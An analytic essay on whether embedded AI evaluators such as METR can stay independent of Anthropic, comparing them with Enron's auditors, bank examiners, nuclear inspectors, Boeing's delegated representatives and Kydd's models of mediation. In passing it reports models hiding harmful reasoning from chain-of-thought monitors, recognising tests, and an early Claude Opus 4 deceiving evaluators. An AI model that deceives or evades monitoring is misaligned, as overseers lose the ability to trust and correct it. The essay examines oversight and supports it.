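The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships kept off its balance sheet. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to a report by the U.S. Senate (2002). Andersen's consultants had helped design some of the partnerships that its auditors then had to judge. Enron called the arrangement "an integrated audit", and its board took comfort in how closely the two firms worked together.

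Carl Bass, who worked in an Andersen unit that advised the firm's other auditors on accounting questions, began objecting to Enron's practices as early as 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. Andersen removed him from his Enron role in March 2001 at Enron's request. An Andersen executive wrote "Client sees need to replace Carl" in a handwritten note quoted by Fox News.

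Members of Enron's board told Senate investigators that Andersen never passed on its concerns, although it had regular chances to speak to them without Enron's managers in the room. Andersen lacked a good enough reason to speak up. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, described the auditor's position to the Los Angeles Times (2002): "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." More access would not have helped, because Andersen already knew enough to be worried.

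Andersen also shows the limits of reputation as a safeguard. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, and it gave up its licences there in 2002 after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned. The firm's reputation was worth far more to it than Enron's fees, but a partner whose career depended on Enron could have put keeping Enron as a client first.

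Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, a set of rules from the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, restricts the other services an accounting firm can sell to a company it audits. The board's audit committee must approve every service the company buys from its auditor, and the company must tell investors what it pays for each kind. Audit partners have to leave a client after five or seven years, depending on their role. A firm can't audit a company if certain managers at the company were on the firm's audit team during the previous year.

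The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, on which Brundage and colleagues modelled their "auditor of auditors". The act let the board demand an auditor's documents and testimony, fine a firm up to $15 million for an intentional violation, and revoke its registration. But companies still pay their auditors, and Congress did not adopt a proposal to require companies to change audit firms regularly.

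Researchers have since tested whether changing the lead partner helps. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the oversight board's data on US companies from 2008 to 2014. Their sample had 3,300 clients and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. The study can't show the effect of partners staying for 15 years, because the rules prevent that. It also doesn't test changing the firm, since a new partner from the same firm has the same fees to protect. Within those limits, it suggests that a few years of familiarity do less harm than many people assume.

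Among AI evaluators, Accenture most resembles Andersen because it does other business with Anthropic. The restriction on other services is therefore the post-Enron rule that AI evaluation most obviously needs.

### Inspectors who work inside the company

Because Andersen depended on fees, it is hard to tell how much its closeness to Enron mattered by itself. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are a better test, since the companies they inspect don't employ them. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, acted for the US aviation regulator while working for Boeing.

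| Inspectors | Who paid them | Who could dismiss them | Powers behind them | Notable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed bank examiners | The New York Fed | The New York Fed | Legal orders and fines | Failing to act on problems before the 2008 crisis |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, largely from compulsory industry fees | The commission | Fines and orders to shut a reactor | Severe corrosion at Davis-Besse |
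| Boeing's authorised representatives | Boeing | Boeing | The regulator could refuse to certify an aircraft | Withholding concerns about the 737 MAX |
| METR's team at Anthropic | METR, from donations | METR, though Anthropic can end its access | None beyond publication | Too early to judge |

### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of 12 regional banks in the US central banking system, had examiners with offices inside the major banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic has compared embedded AI evaluators to such examiners. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong.

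Beim's report found that examiners often lacked the initiative to act on what they saw, even though they had offices inside the banks, "or sometimes because they had them" (CU Times, 2014). Several people Beim's team spoke to thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and had therefore been less forceful in finding and following up problems, according to Common Dreams (2014). One supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture. New York Fed officials asked Beim to remove the phrase, according to *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014) by ICBA, a trade association for smaller banks.

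The banks could not dismiss an examiner, but they could complain to the examiner's managers. Examiners told Beim how much they needed those managers' support when a bank objected to their work. They also feared making mistakes or contradicting their superiors. Managers wanted consensus and put findings through several layers of review, which weakened the findings. Examiners could therefore have learned to keep quiet even if they had no friends at a bank.

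The same problem could arise at an AI evaluator. Anthropic can't reassign a METR researcher, but METR's leaders have to maintain the relationship with Anthropic and could unintentionally discourage a researcher from pursuing a finding that would damage it. Independent funding would not remove this pressure, but protecting researchers who disagree with their managers might help.

Carmen Segarra's case raised similar worries after the crisis. The New York Fed assigned her to examine Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her in 2012. She said she was dismissed for refusing to change her finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was true. She had secretly recorded meetings, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial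 regulation, thought the recordings showed an institution that had lost track of its priorities. The recordings show how some supervisors talked among themselves, but they cover only one examiner's time at one bank.

It is hard to tell how much the offices inside the banks contributed, because Beim had no comparable group of examiners who worked elsewhere. The New York Fed was also tied to the industry through its board, since banks choose most of the directors of regional Feds. Because of this structure, the think tank Demos argued that the financial sector hardly needed to capture an institution it already "owns".

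Examiners may also hope to work for a bank later. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had no process for deciding when to review the work of examiners who had accepted jobs at companies it regulated, according to Mondaq. AI evaluators could adopt such a review with little effort. If an evaluator took a job at Anthropic, a colleague could check the evaluator's recent work for signs of leniency.

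### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor have placed inspectors at US nuclear plants since a trial in 1974. The commission expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and had resident inspectors at every operating plant by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC generally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Inspectors from regional offices also visit.

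The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats closeness as a risk to manage. Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, but the NRC (2022) discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. They must disclose any earlier relationships with the plant's staff or contractors, and can stay at one plant for at most seven years. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies, but the NRC's rules go beyond disclosure by also trying to prevent new ties.

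Shorter stays reduce the risk that inspectors become too familiar with a site, but they also sacrifice expertise. In the 1990s the limit was five years, and the NRC (1997) worried about balancing objectivity against experience. Its resident inspectors had become less experienced on average, departures had risen in each of the previous four years, and it could not train replacements fast enough. Inspectors also lost money when they moved, according to another NRC document, and the commission supported a legislative proposal to reduce this hardship.

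Choosing between replacing evaluators and keeping those who know the company is harder in AI, because only a few hundred people work in the field. Gipper and colleagues' results suggest that frequent rotation would not improve judgement much. Adding evaluators from a second organisation would provide a fresh look without removing the people who know the company.

Resident inspectors did not prevent one of the nuclear industry's most serious recent lapses. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had been developing for years while resident inspectors were on site.

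Part of the explanation is that the lid sits inside the reactor's containment building, where people can examine it properly only when the reactor is shut down. An inspector can have an office at a plant and still rarely see the part that is failing. Similarly, METR's employee-level access does not cover every record at Anthropic.

The NRC's headquarters also made a questionable decision. In late 2001, its staff wanted the plant shut down by the end of the year so that the owner could check the same part of the reactor for cracks, but the commission let the plant run until February. Its inspector general later found that a wish to reduce the owner's costs had considerably influenced the decision. The staff involved did not live near the plant or work alongside its employees, so rules about social contact and rotation would have made little difference.

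### Boeing employees acting for the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of aircraft certification to manufacturers, under a programme that Congress mandated. At Boeing, authorised representatives checked designs against the FAA's requirements on its behalf. They were Boeing employees, so they had the inside knowledge that embedded AI evaluators want, but almost no independence.

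Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported several cases in which Boeing's representatives had not given the FAA important information that could have made the plane safer, according to AirInsight. In 2016, a representative had raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and they did not lead to adequate design changes, according to Business Jet Traveler. As at Andersen, the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

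Government staff could not always resist Boeing either. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). So a better channel from Boeing's representatives to the FAA would have solved only part of the problem.

The disclosure rules were also weak. Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The law did not require Boeing to report the result to the FAA or to airlines, and the committee argued that it should have.

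METR's position is much better than that of Boeing's representatives, since METR chooses and pays its own staff. The Boeing case is more relevant to proposals to let AI companies' own safety teams certify models for a government. It also supports letting evaluators contact officials or the board directly, as Leicht and the AI Evaluator Forum recommend, so that a warning can reach them even if a manager is unwilling to pass it on.

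### Where the comparison with AI fails

Even Gujarat's dishonest auditors worked under a regulator that could close a factory. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had the electricity or water cut off at least once at about 10 per cent of the factories in the sample, so factories had reason to clean up when audits became more accurate. More accurate reports about AI may not reduce risk in the same way, because an evaluator such as METR can't fine Anthropic or stop it from using a model.

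The older systems also had standards that inspectors could check compliance against. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a college could measure the same chimney soon after the auditor. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled depended much more on judgement. If a second evaluator reached a different figure, nobody would know which one was wrong, so a bonus for accuracy could reward agreement instead.

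Re-checks could still work for the factual parts of an AI evaluation. A second evaluator could rerun the same test, confirm that a quotation from a transcript is accurate, or count the answers to a staff survey. Such a check would have caught the missing answer that METR found in Anthropic's evidence. Re-checks would be much less useful for judging how worrying the evidence is.

Settled standards can also give false confidence. The 737 MAX met the FAA's requirements, but Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the problem was that it "was compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. AI evaluators have fewer standards to apply, but they are also freer to investigate a danger that no rule covers.

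Random assignment would be hard to copy in AI evaluation because it needs several auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. An AI evaluator that replaced METR at Anthropic would need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that complex clients might need the same auditor for more than a year. A government could assign AI evaluators for two or three years at a time, but it would first need more than one capable evaluator.

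AI evaluators have the advantage of being able to publish their findings. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, and Beim thought excessive secrecy had let gatekeepers at the New York Fed protect the banks. The accounting oversight board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic and describe what the company has redacted, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing if METR starts to judge the company more leniently.

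## Whether evaluators' findings change what companies do

An evaluator without legal power has to persuade a company to act, or pass its findings to someone who can pressure the company. It has four main ways of doing this.

| Channel | Does it need access? | Does it need independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice before a release or publication | Yes, and early enough for the company to change something | Less, because the company can check the advice itself |
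| Public criticism | Only if the evidence is inside the company | Yes, including the freedom to publish |
| Threat to withdraw | Yes, since an outsider has no access to give up | Yes, since the evaluator must be able to manage without the company |
| Use of findings by investors, customers, regulators or staff | It depends on the finding | Yes, when these people can't check the evidence |

Private advice relies least on the evaluator's reputation, because an engineer can confirm a software flaw no matter who reports it. In its May 2026 study of four companies, METR gave each one a private report as well as publishing, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies still make the decisions, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, wants outside assessments to inform those decisions but not to replace internal processes.

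### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic fixed more than these totals suggest, because some of the remaining issues were new and METR had raised others only in conversation.

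The most important correction concerned how Anthropic had trained the models. If a developer penalises a model for writing down harmful reasoning, the model may learn to hide that reasoning, which would make monitors that read its chain of thought less reliable. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

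This is good evidence that an evaluator's question changed what a company believed and wrote. Anthropic looked again because METR had asked, and its findings contradicted its first answer. METR needed access, but not publicity, to ask the question. Anthropic still concluded that the risk was very low, and METR agreed.

The next review took weeks rather than months. Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received METR's draft review on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) says the revision resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on misalignment caused by reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could cause it too.

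METR's main objection was still that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed some misbehaviour, partly because Opus 4.6 could recognise that it was in a test. METR also still recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 per cent of its use of Claude Code, up from 10 per cent. Anthropic could resolve some of METR's other issues by rewriting a passage, but resolving these two would take new experiments and much more monitoring.

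METR also recommended replacing the survey of 16 employees with a more rigorous way of ruling out dangerous capabilities. It criticised the same survey again in its May review of a different Anthropic report. METR expected Anthropic to make only two changes in response to that review, correcting its account of the missing survey answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools that employees had considered. METR still objected to the survey's answer options and to Anthropic's overall argument.

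In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from February's "very low" to "low" and was less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's implications for cybersecurity. METR may not have prompted either change. It had not been asking for a higher misalignment rating, because it had agreed in March that the risk from misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6 was very low. In May it recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of faster AI progress, and the August report discussed some, but Anthropic was already monitoring for such signs in February and might have reported them anyway.

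### Findings that came after the release

These reviews came too late to affect whether Anthropic released the models. Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks when METR finished its sabotage review, and without those weeks of use, METR (2026) would have been less confident that the risk was very low. By the time METR published its May review, Anthropic had developed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The review did not cover that model, so readers learned little from it about the model's risk. METR's criticisms could still improve the next report.

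There is no documented case of an outside evaluator's findings delaying the release of a frontier model. The closest case may be Apollo Research's 2025 advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had shown high rates of deception in Apollo's tests. Anthropic disclosed the advice when it released a later version, and said it had largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic also said its own staff had seen similar behaviour, so it might have made the fixes without Apollo.

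The US government delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to limit the model at first to "trusted partners", to allow time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July 2026, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). METR had published a summary of its own evaluation on 26 June, but OpenAI had not limited the release in response to anything an evaluator had already found.

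Private advice may have delayed other releases without the public knowing, since a confidentiality agreement could prevent the evaluator from disclosing what happened. An evaluator could make such cases easier to trace by publishing the date it gave its advice, even if it had to keep the advice secret.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect company directors, can also request an external review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Such a review would reach people with some power over Anthropic's management, whereas METR's reviews went first to the company's staff.

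### Anthropic's November threshold statement

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic's accelerating research, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is a doubling of the baseline rate of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling.

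In an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said its decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on the performance of its current models. Zinner compared three versions of the filing, which show that Anthropic's position was changing before METR published anything.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic files the first public version, which says it has not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
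| 2 November | Anthropic adds that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold by itself, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

Anthropic had been warning about faster progress for months. In June, two of its staff wrote that Claude was producing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase and that AI might be able to build its own successors before most institutions were ready, according to Fortune (2026).

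The 2 November warning does not rule out METR's influence, though. METR had finished its work by 29 October, two Anthropic researchers had helped with it, and Anthropic had to read the report before publication to decide what to redact. Anthropic could therefore have been responding to METR's findings before the public saw them. But both organisations were studying the same internal data, which could have led Anthropic to the same conclusion without METR.

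Anthropic had other reasons to update the filing that week. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the 10 November version also set a price range for the shares. Companies often revise such filings after SEC comments, and may also do so because of new business developments or their own disclosure choices, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). ETV Bharat reported that, on the day METR published, Sam McCandlish had also said Anthropic would soon report where it stood against its safety policy.

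How much credit METR deserves depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. Suppose Anthropic had an 80 per cent chance of making the statement by 10 November without METR's assessment and a 90 per cent chance with it. If the assessment could only make the statement more likely, it would have been decisive in about 11 per cent of the cases where Anthropic made the statement (0.1 / 0.9). If the chance without METR was 20 per cent, the assessment would have been decisive in about 78 per cent of those cases (0.7 / 0.9). Nobody outside Anthropic knows which scenario is closer to the truth, and the dates alone don't show it.

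METR's assessment may have had a more limited effect. Companies can be liable for misleading investors, so after METR reported that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, Anthropic would have found it harder to keep telling investors only that it might meet the threshold soon.

However, investors would not necessarily use the finding to demand more caution, because someone buying shares in Anthropic could see faster progress as a reason to pay more. At the top of its price range, the company would be worth about $1.02 trillion, compared with $965 billion in May.

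Meeting the threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once might have. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by people and models, pursue ambitious security research, and test alignment more systematically. In the November filing, it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Even if METR's assessment prompted the statement, it had not led to a pause.

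### The threat to leave

An embedded evaluator can threaten to leave and tell the public why. The threat works only if the company would lose more from the departure than from doing what the evaluator asks, and if it believes the evaluator would leave.

Better access makes an evaluator's threat to leave less believable, unless staying would also do more damage to its credibility. Suppose an evaluator values another year of access at 10 points, and would lose 6 points in credibility by staying after the company ignores a serious warning. It is better off staying, and a company that knows this can ignore the warning. If the evaluator valued the access at only 4 points, it would be better off leaving.

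Leaving also has downsides for the public. The evaluator can no longer see what the company is doing or threaten to leave, and the company may replace it with a more lenient one. But an evaluator that would stay whatever happened could make a company look credible even as the company ignores its findings.

A commenter on LessWrong compared the evaluator's position to having a sibling who tells you everything, until the sibling does something seriously wrong and telling your parents would ruin the relationship. In reply, Buck Shlegeris said that Redwood Research mostly avoids this problem because it could carry on without its official relationships with AI developers, though losing them would be a disappointment. METR could probably survive financially too, given its donors, but it would lose access to internal data that its most distinctive work depends on. For this reason, critics doubt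 that METR can act as a check on Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

An evaluator could make its threat to leave more believable by publishing its conditions for leaving in advance, such as the company blocking a report. In the example, if breaking that promise meant that staying would lose the evaluator 12 points instead of 6, it would leave even though it valued access at 10. The conditions would need to be few and serious, or the evaluator might have to leave over a minor dispute. The evaluator could also refuse a single project, or publish its results with a statement that its access was inadequate, as SecureBio did with Astra.

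There is no documented case of an evaluator ending its work with a frontier AI company in protest, so it is hard to know how much a company would concede to prevent that.

Outside evaluators have a similar problem when they penalise secrecy. Giving a company a bad score for refusing to disclose something removes its incentive to hide poor practices, but the score may be wrong. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, which rated AI companies' safety. It initially rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about its security practices, and some people at Google DeepMind thought this made the ratings less credible. Ranking companies against each other can also pressure them, but it makes them less willing to share information.

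### Influence from inside and pressure from outside

The best evidence that evaluators can influence a company from inside is the correction Anthropic made in 2025 about how it had trained its models. OpenAI also said, in response to the summer 2026 pilot, that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. In both cases an evaluator found something specific that the company could confirm and fix without changing its business plans. There is much less evidence that private advice has persuaded a company to do something expensive, such as postponing a model.

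Public pressure can change what a company does even when critics have no special access to its models. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a change to its Fable 5 model after a backlash over silent downgrades (Fortune, 2026). But customers are less likely to notice a problem with a model that only the company's staff can use.

METR's November assessment drew on inside evidence and was public, and it clearly changed some people's minds. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, revised its timelines. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Christiano was speaking for himself, and because he is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra, his reaction is weak evidence of how people with no connection to METR would respond.

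Mowshowitz was puzzled that people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One explanation is that people discount what a company says about its own progress, especially when it is about to sell shares. If so, METR's independence made the claim more believable, and its access gave it evidence that other outsiders lacked. However, METR's influence on forecasters does not show that its findings changed any company's decisions.

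Anthropic's veto over METR's publications allows a rough comparison of private requests and public pressure. METR (2026) said in its review of the February sabotage report that it wanted future agreements to let Anthropic redact material but not block a whole review, and it repeated this in May. Anthropic gave up the veto for METR's embedded work in terms announced on 15 October, about a month after Amodei's public pledge and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. Anthropic still had a veto over the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October, under terms agreed earlier.

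That sequence suggests that public pressure helped. But Anthropic and three other companies had already agreed to METR's May study without a right to approve the whole report, so METR had won a similar concession before the September pledges. METR's earlier work had also let Anthropic see how METR handled confidential information, which probably made the later terms easier to accept.

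## Why a neutral mediator may be disbelieved: models and statistics

A mediator in an international dispute often knows something that one side needs to know, such as whether its opponent is bluffing. The two sides distrust each other, and the side being told usually can't check the information, so it is useless unless that side believes the mediator. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic were in a similar position, because Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

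*Which Side Are You On?*, a 2003 paper by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, argues that a neutral mediator is not the easiest to believe when warning that the other side will fight unless it gets a concession, though many people expect otherwise. This warning is one of the most common things mediators say, and a mediator who only wants peace has a reason to give it whether or not it is true.

### Kydd's model of a warning

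In Kydd's model, two countries are bargaining over something they can divide, such as territory. One of them, the holder, prefers the present division to war. The other, the challenger, may or may not prefer war, depending on how much fighting would cost it. The game works as follows:

1. Chance sets the challenger's cost of war, and only the challenger learns it.
2. The mediator gets a hint, which may be wrong, about whether the challenger is determined (willing to fight over the present division) or weak (unwilling).
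3. The mediator tells the holder that the challenger is probably determined or probably weak, and may lie.
4. The holder proposes a division, and the challenger accepts it or fights.

The mediator needs its own source for the hint, such as an intelligence service. It can't ask the challenger, because even a weak challenger would claim to be determined if the mediator was going to pass the claim on.

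Economists call a message like the mediator's "cheap talk" because the sender gives up nothing by sending it. Cheap talk can still be believable if the speaker has no reason to mislead. For example, a stranger who asks you the time can normally trust your answer.

If the holder keeps a share x of the territory, the mediator's payoff is b × x, where b measures the mediator's bias. If there is a war, the payoff is b × p − c, where p is the holder's chance of winning and c is the harm the war does to the mediator. If b is above zero, the mediator favours the holder. Kydd calls a mediator neutral if b is zero, which means it doesn't care who gets the territory but still wants to avoid war.

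The holder will believe the mediator only if the mediator does better by telling the truth both when it thinks the challenger is determined and when it thinks the challenger is weak. A neutral mediator does better by telling the truth only when it thinks the challenger is determined.

### An example with numbers

In Kydd's illustration of the model, the holder has 60 per cent of the territory and a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. The damage from a war would be as bad for the holder and the mediator as losing 30 per cent of the territory. For the challenger, the damage could equal a loss of anything from zero to 40 per cent, so there is an even chance it would rather fight than accept the present division. The mediator's hint is right 60 per cent of the time.

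If the holder believes the mediator, it offers the challenger 50 per cent of the territory after hearing "weak" and about 58 per cent after hearing "determined". Kydd's formulas then give these risks of war, as the mediator sees them:

| What the mediator thinks | Risk of war if it says "weak" | Risk of war if it says "determined" |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger is probably weak | 20% | 3% |
| The challenger is probably determined | 30% | 5% |

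Saying "determined" greatly reduces the risk of war in both rows, so a neutral mediator would always say it. The holder can work this out and will therefore ignore the warning even when it is true.

Now suppose the mediator cares about the territory as much as the holder does (b = 1). If it thinks the challenger is weak, its expected payoff is about 0.42 for saying so and 0.41 for a false warning, because an unnecessary concession now hurts the mediator too. If it thinks the challenger is determined, its expected payoff is about 0.40 for warning the holder and 0.38 for keeping quiet about the danger. Honesty gives the mediator a slightly higher expected payoff in both cases, so the holder can believe the mediator.

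With these numbers, the mediator is honest only if b is between about 0.78 and 1.38. Below that range, the mediator is too willing to give away the holder's territory to avoid a war, and one who favours the challenger is even more willing to do this. Above the range, the mediator would have to be what Kydd calls "more royalist than the king", encouraging the holder to risk a war that the holder would prefer to avoid.

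Honest advice doesn't make war less likely in this example, although Kydd concludes that mediation makes conflict less likely. The mediator is equally likely to get either hint, so the average risk of war with honest advice is 12.5 per cent ((20 + 5) / 2). With no mediator, the holder would offer 55 per cent and the risk would also be 12.5 per cent. The holder does slightly better with the advice because it can suit its offer to the challenger it probably faces, which includes taking a bigger risk of war when the challenger is probably weak.

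Honest advice does reduce the risk when the holder would otherwise have conceded nothing. For example, if the challenger's cost of war could be up to twice as high, the risk would fall from 25 to about 21 per cent. So the model gives a good reason to believe a friendly mediator, but less reason to expect that doing so will prevent a war.

### Haig over the Falklands and Chernomyrdin over Kosovo

Kydd illustrates the argument with two mediators who delivered similar warnings. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to persuade Argentina's military government to withdraw. His envoy told General Galtieri, in Spanish, that Britain would fight if negotiations failed and that the United States would support Britain. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

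The warning was true. But Haig admitted that he sympathized with the British, though he tried to act impartially because he thought a mediator had to be neutral. He would have wanted Argentina to believe the British would attack even if he had doubted it himself.

In June 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo. Russian officials had information that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and they told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's latest proposals. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed the warning because Russia sympathised with Serbia and would not have urged it to give in unless the danger was real.

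The contrast fits the model, but it is weak evidence against neutral mediators because neither Haig nor Chernomyrdin was neutral. Haig favoured the listener's opponent, and Chernomyrdin favoured the listener. Milosevic also had much better evidence that his opponent would fight, since NATO had been bombing his country for nearly three months. Kydd acknowledges Andrew Stigler's further objection that Russia's preferences were no longer aligned with Milosevic's and that the threat of invasion was not important.

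Haig's failure shows why good mediators are hard to find. His years of working with British officials let him judge British intentions well, but also made him sympathise with them. The ideal mediator in Kydd's model favours the listener but knows a lot about the other side, and few people do both.

### When each side fears betrayal

A dispute can also continue because each side thinks the other would break an agreement. A second model, from *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), includes a mediator who knows something about whether each side is trustworthy and can share this with the other side.

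Each side chooses whether to cooperate. Both do well if both cooperate, and a side that cooperates alone is worse off than if neither had. If the other side cooperates, a trustworthy side prefers to cooperate too, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it. The mediator gains if both cooperate. Its honesty depends on how it values one side exploiting the other compared with no deal.

A simplified case with one side at risk shows why. Suppose rebels will disarm if the mediator vouches for the government, and that peace is worth 10 points to the mediator and no deal is worth zero. The mediator privately thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the government will keep its word. If the mediator cares only about peace, vouching is worth 2 points (0.2 × 10), which is more than zero, so it vouches. It would do the same at any chance above zero, so the rebels learn nothing from its assurance.

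If the mediator would lose 5 points when the government betrayed the rebels, vouching would be worth −2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5), so the mediator would warn the rebels instead. It would vouch only if it thought the government had more than a one-in-three chance of keeping its word, so the rebels could learn something from what it told them.

In the full model, the mediator has to reassure both sides, so it must prefer no deal to either side exploiting the other. A mediator that favours the rebels could be honest with them about the government. But it would not mind the rebels exploiting the government, so the government could not trust what it said about the rebels. This problem does not arise in the 2003 model, where there is only one listener and favouring that listener makes the mediator believable.

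In the published version, Kydd (2006) says that to be believed in a single round of mediation, a mediator must care about the issue, prefer a moderate outcome and not be too averse to conflict, because a mediator desperate to avoid war will vouch for almost anyone. In both models, a mediator who cares only about peace is not believable.

Much of the apparent disagreement about neutrality comes from differing definitions. Most people would probably call someone who wants a fair compromise neutral, but in Kydd's 2003 model a neutral mediator has no preference about the terms. Robert Rauchhaus used a definition closer to the ordinary one, in which a neutral mediator prefers an outcome between the two possible settlements, and found that such a mediator could be believed. Kydd points out that the two results don't necessarily conflict.

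A mediator who expects to work again also has a reputation to protect. In one version of Kydd's second model, nobody rehires a mediator who has vouched for a side that then cheats. The threat of losing future work can keep a mediator honest if they are indifferent to the terms or slightly biased, but not if they are strongly biased. The threat works less well when one success would be worth more to the mediator than a career of later ones. Kydd thinks Bill Clinton was in that position when he mediated between Israel and the Palestinians in 2000.

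For a mediator to suffer for lying, someone also has to discover the lie. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies face greater consequences for deception because a free press is more likely to expose it.

### Savun's test of the information argument

Burcu Savun tested the idea that bias helps a mediator convey information. According to Bonaudo's *When Does Third Party Mediation Work?* (2021), Savun used 67 episodes from a large database of international mediation in which the mediator's strategy was to provide information. Savun estimated how a mediator felt about each side from the mediator's alliances, trade and past conflicts with that side, then compared the two estimates. This measure of "relative" bias is better than counting a mediator's ties to one side, because a country allied with both sides may favour neither.

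Mediation succeeded more often when the mediator was more biased. Because the study covers only episodes about information, it tests Kydd's first model more fairly than a study of all mediation would. But 67 episodes is a small sample, and an ally may succeed because it can threaten to withhold aid, even if it spends most of its time passing on information.

Kydd accepts that the same problem affects a study he cites to support his argument. Christopher Gelpi examined crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that a challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally. This could mean that the challenger believed its ally's advice to make concessions. But many of the mediators were great powers, so the ally may have forced the challenger to give way.

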